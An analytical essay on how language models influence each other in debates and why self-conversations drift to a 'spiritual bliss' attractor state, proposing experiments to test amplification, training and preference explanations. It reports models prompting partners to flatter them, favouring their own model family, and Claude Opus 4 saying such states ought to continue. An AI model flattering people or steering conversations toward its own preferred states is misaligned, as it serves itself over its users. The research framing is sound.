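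Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score, which is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They interpret scores above 1 as separation, and all eight reported scores lie between 1.50 and 4.08. But the score is above 1 even for two models that behave identically. Suppose the endpoints are single numbers, and each model ends half its debates at 0 and half at 2. Each model's spread is 1, because every endpoint is 1 away from the average. Half the pairs of endpoints between the models are 0 apart and half are 2 apart, so the average squared distance is 2. The score is therefore 2, even though the models are not separated. The diverging paths are better evidence of separation than the score.

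### Which models pulled others

To measure influence, Ko and Geiping draw a line from where model A ends in self-play, $s_A$, to where model B ends, $s_B$. If A ends at $m_A$ when it debates B, its pull towards B is

$$\alpha_{A|B}=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose that, on a single scale, A ends at 0 and B at 10 when each runs on its own. When they debate each other, A ends at 3 and B at 9. A moved 0.3 of the way to B, and B moved 0.1 of the way to A, so B dominates by the difference, 0.2. The gap between them shrank from 10 to 6, a contraction of 40%.

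In the real debates, the distance between the two models was on average 23.6% smaller than in self-play. This contraction ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners, with an average pull of 0.27. It dominated Nemotron by 0.54, GPT-4o mini by 0.51 and Gemini Flash by 0.48, but Qwen 3.5 by only 0.04. GPT-4.1 nano had the largest average pull, 0.67, but it appears in only one of the listed pairs, with another OpenAI model, so its score is weak evidence of how it would respond to other partners.

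Chance variation can also look like influence. Suppose A usually ends at (0, 0), but its self-play debate happened to end at (0, 1), and B ended at (2, 0). If B has no effect on A in the mixed debate, and A ends at its usual (0, 0), the formula still gives a pull of 0.2. The result is the same if A's self-play debate ended at (0, −1). A model with more variable endpoints would therefore seem easier to influence. Comparing one set of self-play debates with a second set would show how much pull to expect from chance alone.

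The style of the messages provides more direct evidence. Another language model rated each message for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. In self-play, Haiku scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, and the next highest model scored 0.12. Models paired with Haiku also showed the largest increase in such comments. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 did most to make their partners flatter them or praise the conversation. Anthropic separately found that Haiku 4.5 most often discusses the conversation itself. Haiku's habit appears in both debates and free conversations, which suggests that it comes from the model rather than the prompt.

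No model changed partners during a debate, so these results cannot show how a model responds to a regime shift. To test this, an experimenter could replace Haiku with Grok at turn 10 and bring Haiku back at turn 20. After the first switch, the other model would still have Haiku's early messages in its context, so its style might change only gradually. If the delay disappeared when the experimenter removed those messages at the switch, the messages would be its cause.

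A model's behaviour may depend on who its partner is as well as on what the partner says. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted with more apparent concern for models of their own family than for other models. They stress that this behaviour may have causes other than concern. An experimenter could separate the effect of the partner's identity from that of its messages by keeping the messages the same and changing only what the model is told about who wrote them.

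*models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026) is an online post that collects open-ended conversations between copies of many models. In the comments, a reader measured repetition by how much a compression program could shrink each transcript. Transcripts from six pairs of different models shrank by factors of 3.2 to 3.8, while those from the same models talking to themselves shrank by factors of 9.7 to 15.5. This informal evidence suggests that copies repeat themselves more, but longer files usually compress better too, so a fair comparison would use equal amounts of text.

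### A small bias, repeated

Ko and Geiping credit the writer Scott Alexander with one explanation of spiritual bliss. Each copy reflects back a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, and the effect compounds. Suppose every message is 5% warmer than the last. After 7 turns, the warmth has grown by a factor of only 1.4, but after 30 turns the factor is

$$1.05^{30}\approx4.3.$$

This would explain why the copies that could stop after about 7 turns rarely reached the spiritual part. It could also explain why mixed pairs behave differently, since two copies have the same bias and neither offsets the other's. If one model in a mixed pair makes each message 5% warmer and its partner makes each message 5% cooler, the messages after 30 turns are about 96% as warm as at the start.

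Warmth cannot grow forever, so the explanation must also cover where it stops. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* suggests that from turn to turn, messages might become simpler, more confident and harder to contradict, and might refer more to the conversation itself. "Everything is one" is simple and hard to contradict, so once two copies agree on it, they have little left to discuss.

Some tendencies level off instead of growing this way. When Ko and Geiping's agents had no side to defend, each model settled at its own level of support for the statements. Grok stayed more supportive and Haiku stayed below the midpoint, but neither became steadily more extreme. Anyone proposing an account based on amplification therefore has to specify which traits grow and why.

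### The role of training

Amplification also doesn't explain which bias gets amplified. The Claude models in the April comparison all ran in the same 30-turn loop with similar instructions, but their conversations ended in different ways. A reader of the post about attractor states found that copies of GPT-4o wrote increasingly detailed plans for consulting "stakeholders" about AI in education. The most natural explanation is that training gives each model its own habits, and repetition then exaggerates some of them.

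The two explanations are compatible, and the best way to study the role of training is to vary it while keeping the conversation loop the same. The post includes versions of the open model OLMo 2 from successive stages of training. By the reader's measure, conversations compressed by a factor of 20.4 after training on example answers, 16.5 after training on preferences between answers, and 15.0 in the final version. The later versions apparently repeated themselves less, though one file per stage is weak evidence.

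The post suggests that a long, strange conversation may weaken the effect of assistant training, so the model falls back on habits from its earlier training on general text. That fits verbatim repetition better than Mythos Preview's conversations, which often stay coherent to the end. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* lists the related possibility that bliss is a failure that occurs when a model reaches its limits, for example because identical copies lose track of which is which. If that confusion is the cause, clearly labelling the two speakers, or giving them different names and histories, should make bliss less common.

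### Do the models prefer the end state?

A third explanation is that the models like the state and steer towards it. With no user to help, a copy might satisfy some other preference. The strongest support is what Claude Opus 4 said when Anthropic showed it transcripts of the conversations, explained how they had come about and asked for its interpretation. It described the conversations as joyous states that might be a form of wellbeing, if it had experiences at all, and concluded that they ought to continue.

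One participant in the discussion thread took this as near-proof of a preference. The thread's author replied that calling a state joyous is different from steering a conversation towards it. Claude would probably describe many other conversations as joyous, including ones it never starts when left alone. Opus 4 gave its verdict while reading finished transcripts, so the verdict cannot show what caused each message.

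Opus 4's statements about itself also depend heavily on the prompt. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that interviewed the model for Anthropic, found that simple changes in wording could make the model insist that it was a person or dismiss the idea that it had any welfare. The self-ratings in Szeider's study changed just as easily when a model received another model's history.

The thread's author also asks why the copies didn't write a guide to building a cheap water filter. Such a guide was among the tasks Opus 4 rated highest when Anthropic gave it pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. But a short poem about a philosophical concept was also among the highest rated, and many of the conversations came close to that, so the argument is weaker than it sounds.

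The early endings are better evidence against a strong preference for this state. Copies that could leave did so after about 7 turns, long before the state usually appears. But they may not have known where the conversation was heading. A fairer test would wait until turn 25, when the state is already visible in the text, and then let each copy continue, stop or start a task.

### Telling the explanations apart

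If the amplification account is right, single replies should be enough to predict how a conversation drifts towards warmth. An experimenter could give a model many isolated messages, from cool to very warm, and measure the warmth of its answers. If the answers were about 5% warmer than the messages, the predicted drift would be that increase compounded over every turn. If real conversations matched the prediction, there would be no need to assume that the model was aiming at anything. A model that steered towards warmth might produce a warmer conversation than predicted, for example by choosing a cooler message now because it would lead to a warmer exchange later.

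Another test would interrupt the drift. In the example with 5% growth, warmth has risen from 1 to 2.7 by turn 20. If the experimenter then removes the earlier messages and replaces the next one with a neutral message about plumbing, warmth falls back to 1. Simple amplification would raise it only to 1.6 over the next ten turns. A model that had the end state as a goal might return to it much faster, and by a different route. Leaving the earlier messages in place would make the result harder to interpret, since a model can resume a subject just because the text is still there.

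The most demanding test would change which messages lead to the state, like swapping the chessboard robot's controls. The experimenter could replace one copy with a program that responds to gratitude and spiritual language with tax advice, and to questions about tax with spiritual language. The remaining copy would need several conversations, with a record of the earlier ones, to discover the new rule. If it then began asking about tax and stopped once the spiritual exchange had started, that would be good evidence that it was steering towards the state. If it kept offering thanks despite the tax advice, habit would be the better explanation, even if it described the conversation happily afterwards.
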